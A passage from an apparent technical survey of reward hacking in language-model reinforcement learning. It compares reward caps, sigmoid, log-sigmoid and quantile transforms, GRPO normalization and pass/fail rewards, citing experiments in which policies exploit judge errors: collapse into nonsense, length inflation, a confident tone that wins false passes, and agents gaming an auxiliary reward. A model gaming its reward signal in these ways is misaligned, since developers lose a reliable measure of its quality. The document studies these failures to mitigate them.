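With $c = 10$ and a heavy tail, $P(U>t) = t^{-3}$, the policy at $t = 1{,}000$ produces an extreme response 1% of the time, at a divergence of about 0.16. At $t = 100{,}000$ it does so once in 10,000 responses, at a divergence of about 0.0025. The average reward rises by at least 10 in both cases. If the extreme scores come from judge errors, 99.99% of the second policy's responses are as good as before and the rest are probably worthless, so average quality has not improved. With a light tail, $P(U>t) = e^{-t}$, the same change in the policy produces a divergence of about 10 at either threshold, so the penalty works as intended.

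A bound on each response's reward rules this out. If rewards lie in a range of width $R$, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits how far the average can rise above the reference model's:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] \;\le\; R\,\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and a divergence of 0.0025, the average reward can rise by at most 0.035. The bound has to apply to each response's reward before averaging. Kwa and colleagues point out that squashing the average instead leaves the problem in place, because a policy can still bring the squashed average close to its maximum through a few extreme responses.

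It is less clear whether reward models have this problem. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a language model with two open reward models, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched directly for high-scoring sequences. Producing the best one in 1% of outputs would raise the average reward by about 0.02, at a divergence of 13.35. This was a limited search of small models from several years ago, and a policy in training can search much longer.

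Yet policies do hack reward models with light-tailed errors. The paper proves that such errors are harmless in the limit of a weak penalty if they are also independent of quality and quality is unbounded. It suggests that hacking occurs because independence fails, so the responses with the largest errors tend to be bad in other ways. Capping the reward doesn't remove this dependence, and a policy can still exploit judge errors within the permitted range.

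How far a policy can move from the reference model within a given reward range depends on the KL coefficient $\beta$. A reward gap of $R$ multiplies the odds between two responses by $e^{R/\beta}$, so rewards between 0 and 1 with $\beta = 0.04$ allow a factor of up to $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. The policy can therefore abandon nearly everything the reference model would write to exploit a bias worth less than one point. A cap of 5 would also leave the 18-point gap between the two correct Wimbledon answers unchanged, since both scored below zero.

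Bounding rewards can also introduce errors when the true reward has a heavy tail. For example, Kwa and colleagues note that clipping a stock-trading agent's profits would remove its incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

### Fixed and moving caps

A reward cap can be fixed or can move with recent scores. Fu and colleagues found that lowering a fixed cap reduced reward hacking. In their main comparison, reward hacking still occurred with a moving cap, $\mathrm{clip}(r,\, \mu - s,\, \mu + s)$, where $\mu$ and $s$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the raw scores.

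The formula suggests why. When the policy finds a way to raise its scores, $\mu$ rises too and takes the cap with it. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and that the running statistics are up to date. The share of responses that would still gain from a slightly higher score is then:

| Average raw score | Fixed cap at 5 | Moving clip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 68% |
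| 5 | 50% | 68% |
| 7 | 2% | 68% |

The fixed cap barely reduces the incentive to raise scores at first, but removes almost all of it by the time the average reaches 7. The moving clip reduces the incentive by about a third throughout training. It limits how much one extreme score can affect an update, but not how high the average can rise.

Running statistics usually lag behind the current scores. If scores jump, most responses may land above $\mu + s$ and receive equal rewards, which slows learning. Once the running mean catches up, the cap rises and the incentive to score higher returns, so the lag can delay the climb in scores without ending it.

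Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, used a closely related method: they subtracted the historical mean from each score, divided by the standard deviation, and clipped the result to between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. Apart from a change of scale, this clips the raw score to within $\delta$ standard deviations of a moving mean. Wider ranges let the policy change more and reach higher rewards late in training, but the higher rewards did not mean better results in human evaluation. Even with a narrow range of $\delta = 0.3$, training looked stable for a while but rewards and other measures drifted steadily upward, which they took as a sign that longer training would end in collapse. Their final recipe added a KL penalty to the clipping, which they found critical for longer runs, and training stayed stable for 10,000 steps.

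A fixed cap can have different effects across reward models and prompts, because only the differences between scores for the same prompt are meaningful. Two equally good reward models can differ by any constant, and one model's typical scores can vary from prompt to prompt. A cap of 5 might be above all the scores for one prompt, where it has no effect, and below all the scores for another, where every response gets the same reward and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

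## Smooth bounded transforms of reward scores

A smooth transform gradually weakens the incentive to score higher, whereas a hard cap removes it abruptly at the cap. A common choice is the sigmoid of the difference between a response's score and a reference response's score, which follows from how developers train reward models.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. As Lambert explains, it gives each item a positive strength $p$ and assumes that item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. A reward model outputs the logarithm of this strength, so $p = e^r$ and

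$$P(y \succ y_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{e^{r}}{e^{r}+e^{r_{\mathrm{ref}}}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}})}} = \sigma(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Fu and colleagues call training on this probability Preference As Reward (PAR). Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt does not change the PAR reward, but it can change which scores a fixed cap clips.

The slope of the sigmoid at a gap of $d$ is $\sigma(d)(1-\sigma(d))$:

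| Gap to the reference | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.982 | 0.998 |
| Slope | 0.25 | 0.105 | 0.018 | 0.0025 |

The policy usually starts as a copy of the reference model, so its gaps start near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest and learning is fastest. At a gap of 6, the slope is a hundredth as steep. With a KL coefficient of 0.001 and no sigmoid, a compliment that adds 0.01 points to the raw score multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000. The sigmoid reduces that factor to about 12 at a gap of 0 and 1.2 at a gap of 4.

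The sigmoid is just as flat at the bottom, so the policy learns little from differences between responses that score far below the reference. The reward is also only the judge's estimate of a preference. In the Wimbledon example, the judge scored the two correct answers 18 points apart. If the Farah answer were the reference, it would earn 0.5 and the Djokovic answer almost 1, so a spurious difference would account for almost half the reward range.

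### The log-sigmoid and adding rewards

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, take the logarithm of the same probability. They start from a goal: the policy should produce the reference model's responses, reweighted by the probability that each is "good". Training with a KL penalty multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{u/\beta}$, where $u$ is the reward. Setting $u$ to the log-probability of being good achieves the goal, and if "good" means better than a reference response, then

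$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With a KL coefficient of 1, raw scores multiply the odds in favour of the second by 10, and the log-sigmoid multiplies them by only 1.01.

This reward has an upper bound of zero and no lower bound. Its slope is $1-\sigma(d)$, which is 0.98 at a gap of −4, 0.5 at 0 and 0.018 at 4. The reward flattens above the reference much like the sigmoid, but far below the reference the incentive to improve stays almost as strong as with raw scores.

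The log-sigmoid has no lower bound, which is useful when a developer adds several rewards. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another has a 45% chance on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw scores add up to the same total because the second response's harmlessness makes up for its poor helpfulness. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 and 0.45, so the balanced response scores higher. It would also score higher with plain sigmoids, but they would give a response with chances of 1% and 99% the same total as one with 50% and 50%. The multiplication assumes that the two judgements are independent for a given response. It also relies on both reward models, so a response that fools both still gets a high reward.

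In experiments with a small PaLM 2 model trained with PPO, taking the log-sigmoid of the score minus a reference score gave higher win rates than using raw scores at every distance from the starting model. At similar distances, the trained model also relied less on two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. Both parts of the transform were necessary, since subtracting the reference score alone changed nothing, and the log-sigmoid with a reference score fixed at zero did worse than the raw score. For helpfulness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues set the reference at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores for each prompt, so that the reward flattened only once a response was good.

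### Bounded preferences and quantiles

The argument for a bound does not depend on using a separate reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider objectives of the form

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\,[\Psi(p(y \succ y'))] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $p(y \succ y')$ is the probability that people prefer the policy's response $y$ to a comparison response $y'$, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. Training on Bradley–Terry scores corresponds to $\Psi(q) = \log(q/(1-q))$, which has no bound. It rewards an increase from 99% to 99.6% as much as one from 50% to 73%. If people always prefer one response to another, the implied score gap is infinite, and the optimal policy never produces the loser, whatever the KL coefficient. Small samples can create this situation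 by chance. When 80% of people prefer a response, it wins all of three comparisons about half the time.

Their alternative, IPO, sets $\Psi(q) = q$, so the objective is the preference probability itself. PAR averaged over several reference responses has the same form, but uses the judge's estimates instead of people's preferences. The argument is weaker for reward models than for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that reward models in practice underfit such one-sided data and so avoid infinite scores. Their experiments cover only small illustrative problems.

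The sigmoid also depends on the size of the score gap, which a reward model can get badly wrong. A *quantile reward* avoids this by using only a response's rank among reference responses, so any strictly increasing transformation of the raw scores leaves it unchanged. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) samples 100 reference responses per prompt and rewards a new response with the fraction of them that score lower, counting ties as half. Because the number of reference responses is finite, this reward is a fine discretization of the raw score, with boundaries that adapt to each prompt.

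Ranking can magnify a tiny difference when the reference scores are close together, as with the win rates in *Pref-GRPO*. If the reference scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, a compliment that adds 0.01 points to an average response's score raises its reward by 0.002. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the same compliment raises the reward by 0.04.

In PPO training, the quantile reward achieved better win rates for a given KL divergence than IPO and several other methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and similar win rates on summarization. Balashankar and colleagues also tested resistance to hacking by adding "Sure" to the start of preferred responses in the reward model's helpfulness training data, then to the start of the worse responses in the test set. The calibrated reward models were more accurate than the uncalibrated ones. The transform is unlikely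 to explain this, because converting scores to ranks cannot reverse the order of two responses to the same prompt. The test also measured the accuracy of reward models, not the behaviour of policies trained on them.

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use quantiles to make the normalizing constant in the exact optimal policy under a KL penalty easy to compute. This constant is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses, and rare high scores dominate it. For normally distributed scores and $\beta = 0.1$, they calculate that a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples. With quantile rewards, the constant is $\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$ for every prompt, so the policy can learn from individually scored responses. On LeetCode programming problems, their model had an average pass rate of 32.7%, against 30.2% for DPO. It was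 also less biased towards long answers than DPO, but the quantile transform probably wasn't the cause, because REBEL, a method that uses differences between raw scores, was less biased too.

### The PAR experiments

Fu and colleagues ran their main comparison on Google's Gemma2-2B. They fine-tuned it on the preferred responses in a dataset of about 33,000 preference pairs, trained a reward model that picked the preferred response about 70% of the time, and then ran PPO for one pass through the data. DeepSeek-V3 compared the policy's answers with those of the fine-tuned starting model.

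In a preliminary test, raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced reward hacking, and so did lowering a fixed cap on the reward. In the main comparison, training on raw scores went wrong once the average score reached about 6. Policies trained with PAR or min-max scaling never exceeded that level.

The table gives win rates, adjusted for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. The "best checkpoint" is the version of each policy that had the highest win rate on a separate test set during training.

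| Reward | Win rate after one epoch (%) | Win rate at best checkpoint (%) | Average length after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 50.0 | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 70.5 | 2,008 |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.0 | 69.9 | 3,183 |
| Moving clip | 0.0 | 70.6 | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 72.2 | 1,556 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0 | 69.0 | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 69.4 | 1,207 |

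The raw-score policy collapsed almost completely. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, one such policy wrote about "cosmic threads" and "aeronautical nebulae". Fixes to the reward model itself had mixed results. Averaging the weights of five reward models gave a win rate of 60.7%, but separating length from quality and penalizing large scores both ended at 0%.

All the methods reached similar peaks, with PAR's slightly lower than the raw score's. PAR therefore kept a good policy from deteriorating but did not find a better one. A developer who could measure true quality throughout training could get the same result by stopping early. PAR also scored 1.4 points higher at the end than at its supposed best checkpoint, so differences of a point or two between methods probably mean little.

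In a second epoch, the policy trained with min-max scaling got worse, while the PAR policy did not. But PAR keeps rewarding higher scores past the point where the judge becomes unreliable. The judge's preference probabilities matched the measured win rates only up to about 0.8. That probability corresponds to a gap of 1.4, where the sigmoid still has nearly two-thirds of its maximum slope. Fu and colleagues accept that hacking may be inevitable if training continues indefinitely.

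They then tried four base models and four algorithms on a second dataset of dialogues. DPO served as a comparison, since it has no explicit reward to transform. Under PPO, the raw score led to hacking and then collapse with Llama3.1-8B, while PAR trained steadily. PAR made little difference with Qwen3-4B-Base. The other two algorithms were GRPO and A2C, a simpler relative of PPO that also trains a second network to predict rewards but does not limit the size of each policy update. Their approximate final win rates, where reported, were:

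| Base model | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Raw 0.40, PAR 0.74 | Both stable |
| Gemma2-9B | Raw 0, PAR avoided collapse | Mild late hacking with both |
| Llama3.1-8B | Both stable | Raw 0.52, PAR 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Both stable, little improvement | Raw 0.84, PAR 0.81 |

PAR's largest benefits came where raw-score training collapsed. With Llama3.1-8B, DPO beat both rewards under either algorithm, reaching about 0.74 in the GRPO comparison.

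### Why GRPO weakens the effect

Group normalization restores much of what the sigmoid removes. Suppose four responses score 4, 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference:

| Gap to the reference | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid reward | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Advantage from the sigmoid reward | −1.64 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Advantage from the raw score | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

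The sigmoid rewards lie within 0.02 of one another, but their advantages are as large overall as those from the raw scores. The advantages also barely change as scores rise further. For large gaps, $\sigma(d) \approx 1 - e^{-d}$, so adding 4 points to every score shrinks the differences between rewards by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55. The standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so dividing by it leaves the advantages almost unchanged. This holds until the standard deviation is about as small as the constant that implementations add to it to avoid division by zero.

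The sigmoid still changes the relative sizes of the advantages. Moving from a gap of 6 to 7 raises the advantage by 0.23 instead of 0.89, while the lowest response is penalized more. Training therefore puts more weight on avoiding the worst response and less on producing the highest-scoring one. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) similarly concludes, for a different family of transforms, that normalization cancels a rescaling of binary rewards but generally alters continuous transforms without cancelling them.

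With quantile rewards, by contrast, once all the responses in a group beat every sampled reference response, they all receive exactly 1, so their advantages are zero.

Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would preserve the sigmoid's fading signal. The group above would then have about 1/36 as much influence as a group with the same spacing centred on the reference. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports a related experiment that shows how much the division can matter. Agents in ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, earned 10 points for success, plus a small reward for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. The extra reward could change an episode's total by at most 0.1. But when every attempt in a group failed, they all had the same task reward, and normalization could scale the tiny prediction rewards up to full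 size. The agents learned to predict almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. Cutting the coefficient on the extra reward from 0.1 to 0.01 did not prevent the collapse, but removing the division restored performance to the level reached without the extra reward.

### Steadier training or a weaker incentive

Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to the *critic*, the second network that PPO trains to predict rewards. Very large rewards are hard to predict, and the critic's errors make the advantages unreliable, which causes the policy to change too much. The critic's error was smaller and steadier with PAR. The researchers suggest that raw scores caused less trouble in GRPO because it has no critic.

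They also prove that the sigmoid gives the least noisy gradient among rewards with the same average for each response. For example, a judge that passes a response at random with probability $\sigma(d)$ would produce the same average update with more noise. The proof does not cover the raw score, which has a different average.

Some of the collapses look like optimization failures. In the A2C run with Gemma2-2B, the raw score rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate fell, which is reward hacking. The score then dropped to about 1.7 as the policy got even worse. A policy successfully exploiting the judge would have kept its high score.

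Steadier training cannot explain everything. With Llama3.1-8B under GRPO, the proxy reward kept rising while the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52, and PAR reduced the damage even though GRPO has no critic to stabilize. Fu and colleagues also tried a steeper sigmoid, $\sigma(3(d-3))$, which lies between 0 and 1 like PAR but is steepest 3 points above the reference. With it, the model learned slowly at first and hacked the reward later. Since the bounds were the same, where the reward is steepest must matter too.

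A stronger KL penalty relative to the reward may also explain part of the advantage over raw scores, since a stronger penalty alone reduced hacking in the preliminary test. Min-max scaling divides the score by its running range, so with a range of 20 points it has the same optimal policy as the raw score with a KL coefficient 20 times as large. PAR's slope never exceeds 0.25, so the penalty is at least four times as strong relative to a small change in score. The log-sigmoid experiments are better evidence that the transform weakens the incentive to exploit the judge, because they compared policies at similar distances from the starting model and still found fewer shortcuts.

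Pop-Art, the method from the Atari experiments, could help separate the explanations because it normalizes the critic's targets without changing the objective. If it prevented hacking as well as PAR does, the critic would be the likely cause.

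## Why a pass/fail reward can still be climbed

Training follows the average of many verdicts. When a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, that average is the *pass rate*, the probability that a response drawn from the policy gets a pass. For a prompt $x$ whose passing responses form the set $C$,

$$p_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[\,r(x,y)\,] = \sum_{y \in C} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

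The set $C$ stays fixed during training, while the probabilities change. A language model computes these probabilities from its parameters $\theta$ through smooth functions, so a small change in $\theta$ produces a small change in each probability and in their sum, the pass rate. The pass rate can therefore rise gradually from 0 to 1, even though each reward is either 0 or 1.

The gradient comes from the same identity as the policy gradient. Let $g_+$ be the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over passing responses and $g_-$ the average over failing ones. Then $\nabla_\theta p = p\,g_+$. Since the probabilities of all responses sum to one, $p\,g_+ + (1-p)\,g_- = 0$, and subtracting $p$ times this zero gives the form that Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, use to compare algorithms:

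$$\nabla_\theta p = p(1-p)\,(g_+ - g_-)$$

Each update makes the policy's responses more like those that pass and less like those that fail, whatever the reason for the passes.

Suppose responses that begin by restating the question pass 52% of the time, and all others pass 50% of the time. If a share $q$ of responses have this habit, the pass rate is $0.50 + 0.02q$, which rises with $q$. No single verdict shows the effect, since 48% of the responses with the habit fail and half of those without it pass. This makes the effect harder to detect than if a fine-grained judge gave the habit 0.02 extra points, but the average gradient is exactly the same.

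### How much the noise slows learning

The difference between two averages, each over $n$ independent responses, has a standard error of $\sqrt{(v_1+v_2)/n}$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the variances of a single reward. A difference of $d$ therefore equals two standard errors when

$$n = \frac{4(v_1+v_2)}{d^2}$$

A pass/fail reward with pass rate $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.25 when $p$ is near 0.5. Distinguishing a pass rate of 0.50 from one of 0.52 therefore takes about 5,000 responses of each kind. If the mean of a continuous score differs by the same 0.02 and the standard deviation within each kind is 0.05, the variance is 0.0025 and 50 responses of each kind are enough.

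The hundredfold difference depends on an assumption about how scores relate to verdicts. It holds if the judge passes each response at random with a probability equal to its score. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, uses this construction to turn a continuous reward into a binary one with the same objective. A fixed threshold can be much more efficient. For normally distributed scores with means of 0.50 and 0.52:

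| Reward | Pass rate without and with the habit | Responses needed of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous score | – | 50 |
| Pass if the score exceeds 0.51 | 42%, 58% | 78 |
| Pass if the score exceeds 0.65 | 0.13%, 0.47% | about 2,200 |
| Random pass with probability equal to the score | 50%, 52% | about 5,000 |

Binarizing scores at the midpoint between two means raises the number of responses needed to detect the difference by less than 60%. The medical statistics paper *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect* shows that a trial needs about 60% more patients when it sorts them into responders and non-responders at the midpoint, and that any other threshold requires even more. So thresholding a score offers little protection against a habit that shifts scores near the cutoff.

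Even 5,000 is a small number for a training run. If half of the roughly 410,000 responses in one of Weng and colleagues' runs had the habit, a difference of 0.02 in the pass rate would be about 13 standard errors. If only 1% of responses had it, the same difference would take about 250,000 responses in total to reach two standard errors. These figures assume that the habit is the only systematic difference between the two kinds of response. They also treat the policy as fixed, but a policy in training starts to change long before the difference would be statistically significant.

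Small steps also compound. Russo considers a policy that chooses equally often between two options with pass rates of 49.5% and 50.5%, and learns to imitate its own successes. After one round it picks the better option 50.5% of the time, which closes only 1% of the gap to the best policy. But each round multiplies the odds of picking the better option by 1.02, so after 230 exact rounds the policy would pick it 99% of the time.

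### Two sources of a graded pass rate

A language model used as a judge can pass a response on one run and fail it on the next. If $s(x,y)$ is the chance that response $y$ passes, the pass rate is

$$p_\theta(x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,s(x,y)$$

Here $s$ acts as a continuous score between 0 and 1, although the judge never reports it.

With a fixed judge, $s$ is always 0 or 1, but the pass rate can fall between them because the policy's responses vary. A habit appears in many different answers and can change the share that pass. For example, writing out the intermediate steps of a calculation prevents some arithmetic slips, so more answers are correct, even if the verifier checks only the final number. If the policy always wrote the same response to a prompt, its pass rate on that prompt would be exactly 0 or 1 and could not rise gradually.

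The chance of a pass also changes as the policy writes a response. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) shows that with a 0/1 reward, the advantage of each step equals the change it makes to the probability of eventual success. Suppose half the responses start by restating the question, and the chance of a pass is 0.51 before the first sentence and 0.52 after a restatement. The restatement then has an advantage of 0.01. PPO's critic can in principle estimate these probabilities directly. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it recovers the advantage of each step only by averaging over many responses.

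Judge errors do not necessarily change what the policy learns. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, assume that every correct response passes with probability $t$ and every incorrect one with probability $f$. If a share $c$ of responses are correct, the observed pass rate is

$$p = f + (t-f)\,c$$

If correct responses pass with probability $t$ and incorrect ones with probability $f$, then as long as $t$ exceeds $f$, the pass rate rises with the share of correct responses. Grading errors only make it rise more slowly. Rad and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping some verdicts while training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks. Accuracy rose through training when $t$ was greater than $f$ and fell when it was smaller. Their theory predicts that noisy training eventually reaches the same accuracy as clean training, but a real run has a limited budget and may end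 before then. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the runs with $t - f = 0.3$ scored 14.6 when false passes predominated and 16.0 when false fails did, compared with 20.8 for clean verdicts.

The result changes if the error rate depends on something the policy can control. Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, and half the policy's answers are correct, for a pass rate of 60%. Now suppose a confident tone raises the chance that an incorrect answer passes to 35% but lowers the share of correct answers to 48%. The pass rate becomes $0.9 \times 0.48 + 0.35 \times 0.52$, or 61.4%, so training reinforces the tone even though it makes the answers worse. The judge is still far better than chance with either tone. Gupta and Joshi conclude that such learnable errors matter more than the overall error rate and have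 caused training runs to stall or collapse.

### The objectives of common algorithms

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several algorithms for pass/fail rewards maximize

$$J_h(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,[\,h(p_\theta(x))\,]$$

and differ only in the increasing function $h$. The simplest policy gradient method, REINFORCE, uses the reward itself as the weight on each response, so it maximizes the pass rate and $h(p) = p$.

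In *rejection sampling*, the policy writes several responses and then learns to imitate those that pass. The average update is $g_+$, which equals $\nabla p / p$, the gradient of $\log p$. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big)$$

Thrampoulidis and colleagues independently derived the same arcsine objective. The derivative $h'(p)$ is the weight that each algorithm gives to a prompt:

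| Pass rate on the prompt | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| GRPO | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 | 10 |

These weights are the limits for very large groups. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that averaging over the passes among $N$ responses maximizes a truncated version of the logarithm, whose weight is $(1-(1-p)^N)/p$. With eight responses and a pass rate of 1%, the weight is 7.7 instead of 100, because 92% of groups contain no pass. Similarly, GRPO gets closer to maximizing the plain pass rate as developers increase the small constant they add to the standard deviation.

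Researchers disagree about which objective is best. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any function over the plain pass rate. On a single prompt, every increasing $h$ has the same optimum, and a sufficiently flexible policy would maximize all of them by producing only passing responses. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* argues for the logarithm, the usual objective in supervised learning. Its method divides by the group's mean reward instead of the standard deviation, and it outperformed both GRPO and a plain pass-rate method in every setting tested.

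All of these objectives increase with the observed pass rate, so none distinguishes a correct answer from an incorrect one that passes. For reward hacking, this matters more than the choice of $h$, though the weights can still affect how much influence false passes have. Suppose a policy solves a hard problem 1% of the time, and the verifier passes every correct answer and 2% of incorrect ones. The observed pass rate is then about 3%, and two-thirds of the passes are false. GRPO gives this prompt almost six times the weight that REINFORCE does. Giving hard prompts more weight is useful when the verifier is accurate, but these are also the prompts where false passes can easily outnumber real ones.

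### Where the climb ends

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out where GRPO with a KL penalty would take the pass rate on one prompt. Under group normalization, a pass has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a fail has one of $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. The gap between them is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With a KL coefficient of $\beta$, exact optimization multiplies the reference model's odds of passing by the exponential of this gap divided by $\beta$. If each round uses the pass rate from the previous round to compute advantages, then

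$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}}\right)$$

where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model's pass rate and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

With $p_{\mathrm{ref}} = 0.2$, $\beta = 1$ and a negligible $\varepsilon$, the pass rate goes from 0.20 to 0.75, then 0.72 and 0.70, and settles near 0.68, a *fixed point* that the recursion maps to itself. The recursion can have several fixed points, and for some settings the pass rate oscillates instead of settling. Every fixed point lies above $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ because the exponential is always greater than 1. A prompt with a pass rate of exactly zero stays at zero.

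Mroueh tested the theory by training a model with half a billion parameters on school maths problems with $\beta = 0.1$. The model's average pass rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%, but barely changed on questions it had never solved before training. The theory predicts an increase, but a much larger one. At $\beta = 0.1$, one exact round would multiply the odds of passing by at least $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. The recursion is a poor guide to how much a real run will improve because it assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and fully solves each round's optimization problem, and it leaves out GRPO's limit on how far an update can shift probabilities.

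The pass rate in the recursion is the judge's pass rate, which includes false passes. Exact optimization multiplies the probability of every passing response, true or false, by the same factor. If a tenth of the reference model's passes were false, a tenth would still be false at the fixed point. In the example above, false passes would grow from 2% to 6.8% of all responses, and correct answers from 18% to 61%.

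One advantage of a pass/fail reward is that an exaggerated exploit earns no more than a mild one if both pass, whereas a fine-grained score can reward it more. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that all policies that always pass get the same average reward, whether they repeat one acceptable answer or produce every acceptable answer. A small KL penalty breaks the tie in favour of the *filtered model*, which is the reference model restricted to its passing responses, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

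Real policies may not reach the filtered model. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies on a problem with three acceptable answers. One nearly matches the filtered model's mix of answers and passes 93% of the time, while the other gives a single answer 88% of the time and passes 98% of the time. When the KL coefficient is small enough, the second policy scores higher on the objective because its higher pass rate outweighs its distance from the reference model. In Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO, which has no KL penalty, the type of correct response that was most common at the start eventually takes over. By the same logic, a type of wrong response that always passed could also take over if it began as the most common way to pass.

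### Merging grades when policies are random

A threshold can also change which behaviour scores best. Russo illustrates this with 100 options whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. One option has an average reward of 0.9, and its rewards are usually close to that. The others average 0.5, but their rewards tend to be close to 0 or close to 1. With a pass mark of 0.8, the first option passes 92% of the time and a typical other option about 30%, a wider gap than the one between their averages. With a pass mark of 0.99, the first option passes only 1.5% of the time and a typical other option about 6%, so training would favour the more erratic options despite their lower average reward.

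Merging grades without ever reversing their order might seem safer. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy a *simplification* of the true reward if it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, gives equal values to policies whose true values are equal, and ties at least one pair of policies whose true values differ.

Suppose there are three possible responses with these values:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
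| True value | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pass/fail reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If a policy must always give the same response, pass/fail simplifies the ranking by tying A with B and placing both above C. But language models sample their responses, so a policy can also mix them. A policy that gives A 80% of the time and C 20% of the time has a true value of 0.8 and a pass rate of 0.8. A policy that always gives B has a true value of 0.5 and a pass rate of 1. Moving from the mixture to B therefore raises the proxy reward by 0.2 but lowers the true value by 0.3.

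The same choice arises whenever an ambitious approach sometimes fails. If a policy can either attempt a full solution that works four times out of five or write a mediocre answer that always passes, a pass/fail reward favours the mediocre answer. A stricter test can instead favour a risky policy whose true value is lower. If only A passes, a policy that gives A 40% of the time and C otherwise has a pass rate of 0.4, while one that always gives B has a pass rate of 0, even though the mixture's true value is 0.4 and B's is 0.5.

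Mixtures of A and C can have any true value between 0 and 1, and the pass/fail reward gives each mixture its true value. Always giving B has a true value of 0.5, the same as a 50/50 mixture. If the proxy reward for B is higher than 0.5, the proxy ranks B above some better mixtures, and if it is lower, the proxy ranks B below some worse ones. Only a reward of exactly 0.5 avoids both errors, and then the proxy is identical to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues' result for randomized policies generalizes this example: if neither reward is constant, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. This holds even among only policies whose value is close to the maximum, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

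## How policies exploit pass/fail judges during training

Suppose a judge scores responses from 0 to 1 and a developer binarizes the scores with a pass mark of 0.5. An empty response that scores 0.3 then earns nothing, so a policy can no longer pursue that partial reward. But if the judge gives the empty response 0.6, it earns as much as a correct answer that scores 0.95. Binarization removes the reward for raising a score slightly without crossing the pass mark, but it gives full reward to every *false pass*, a wrong response that the judge accepts.

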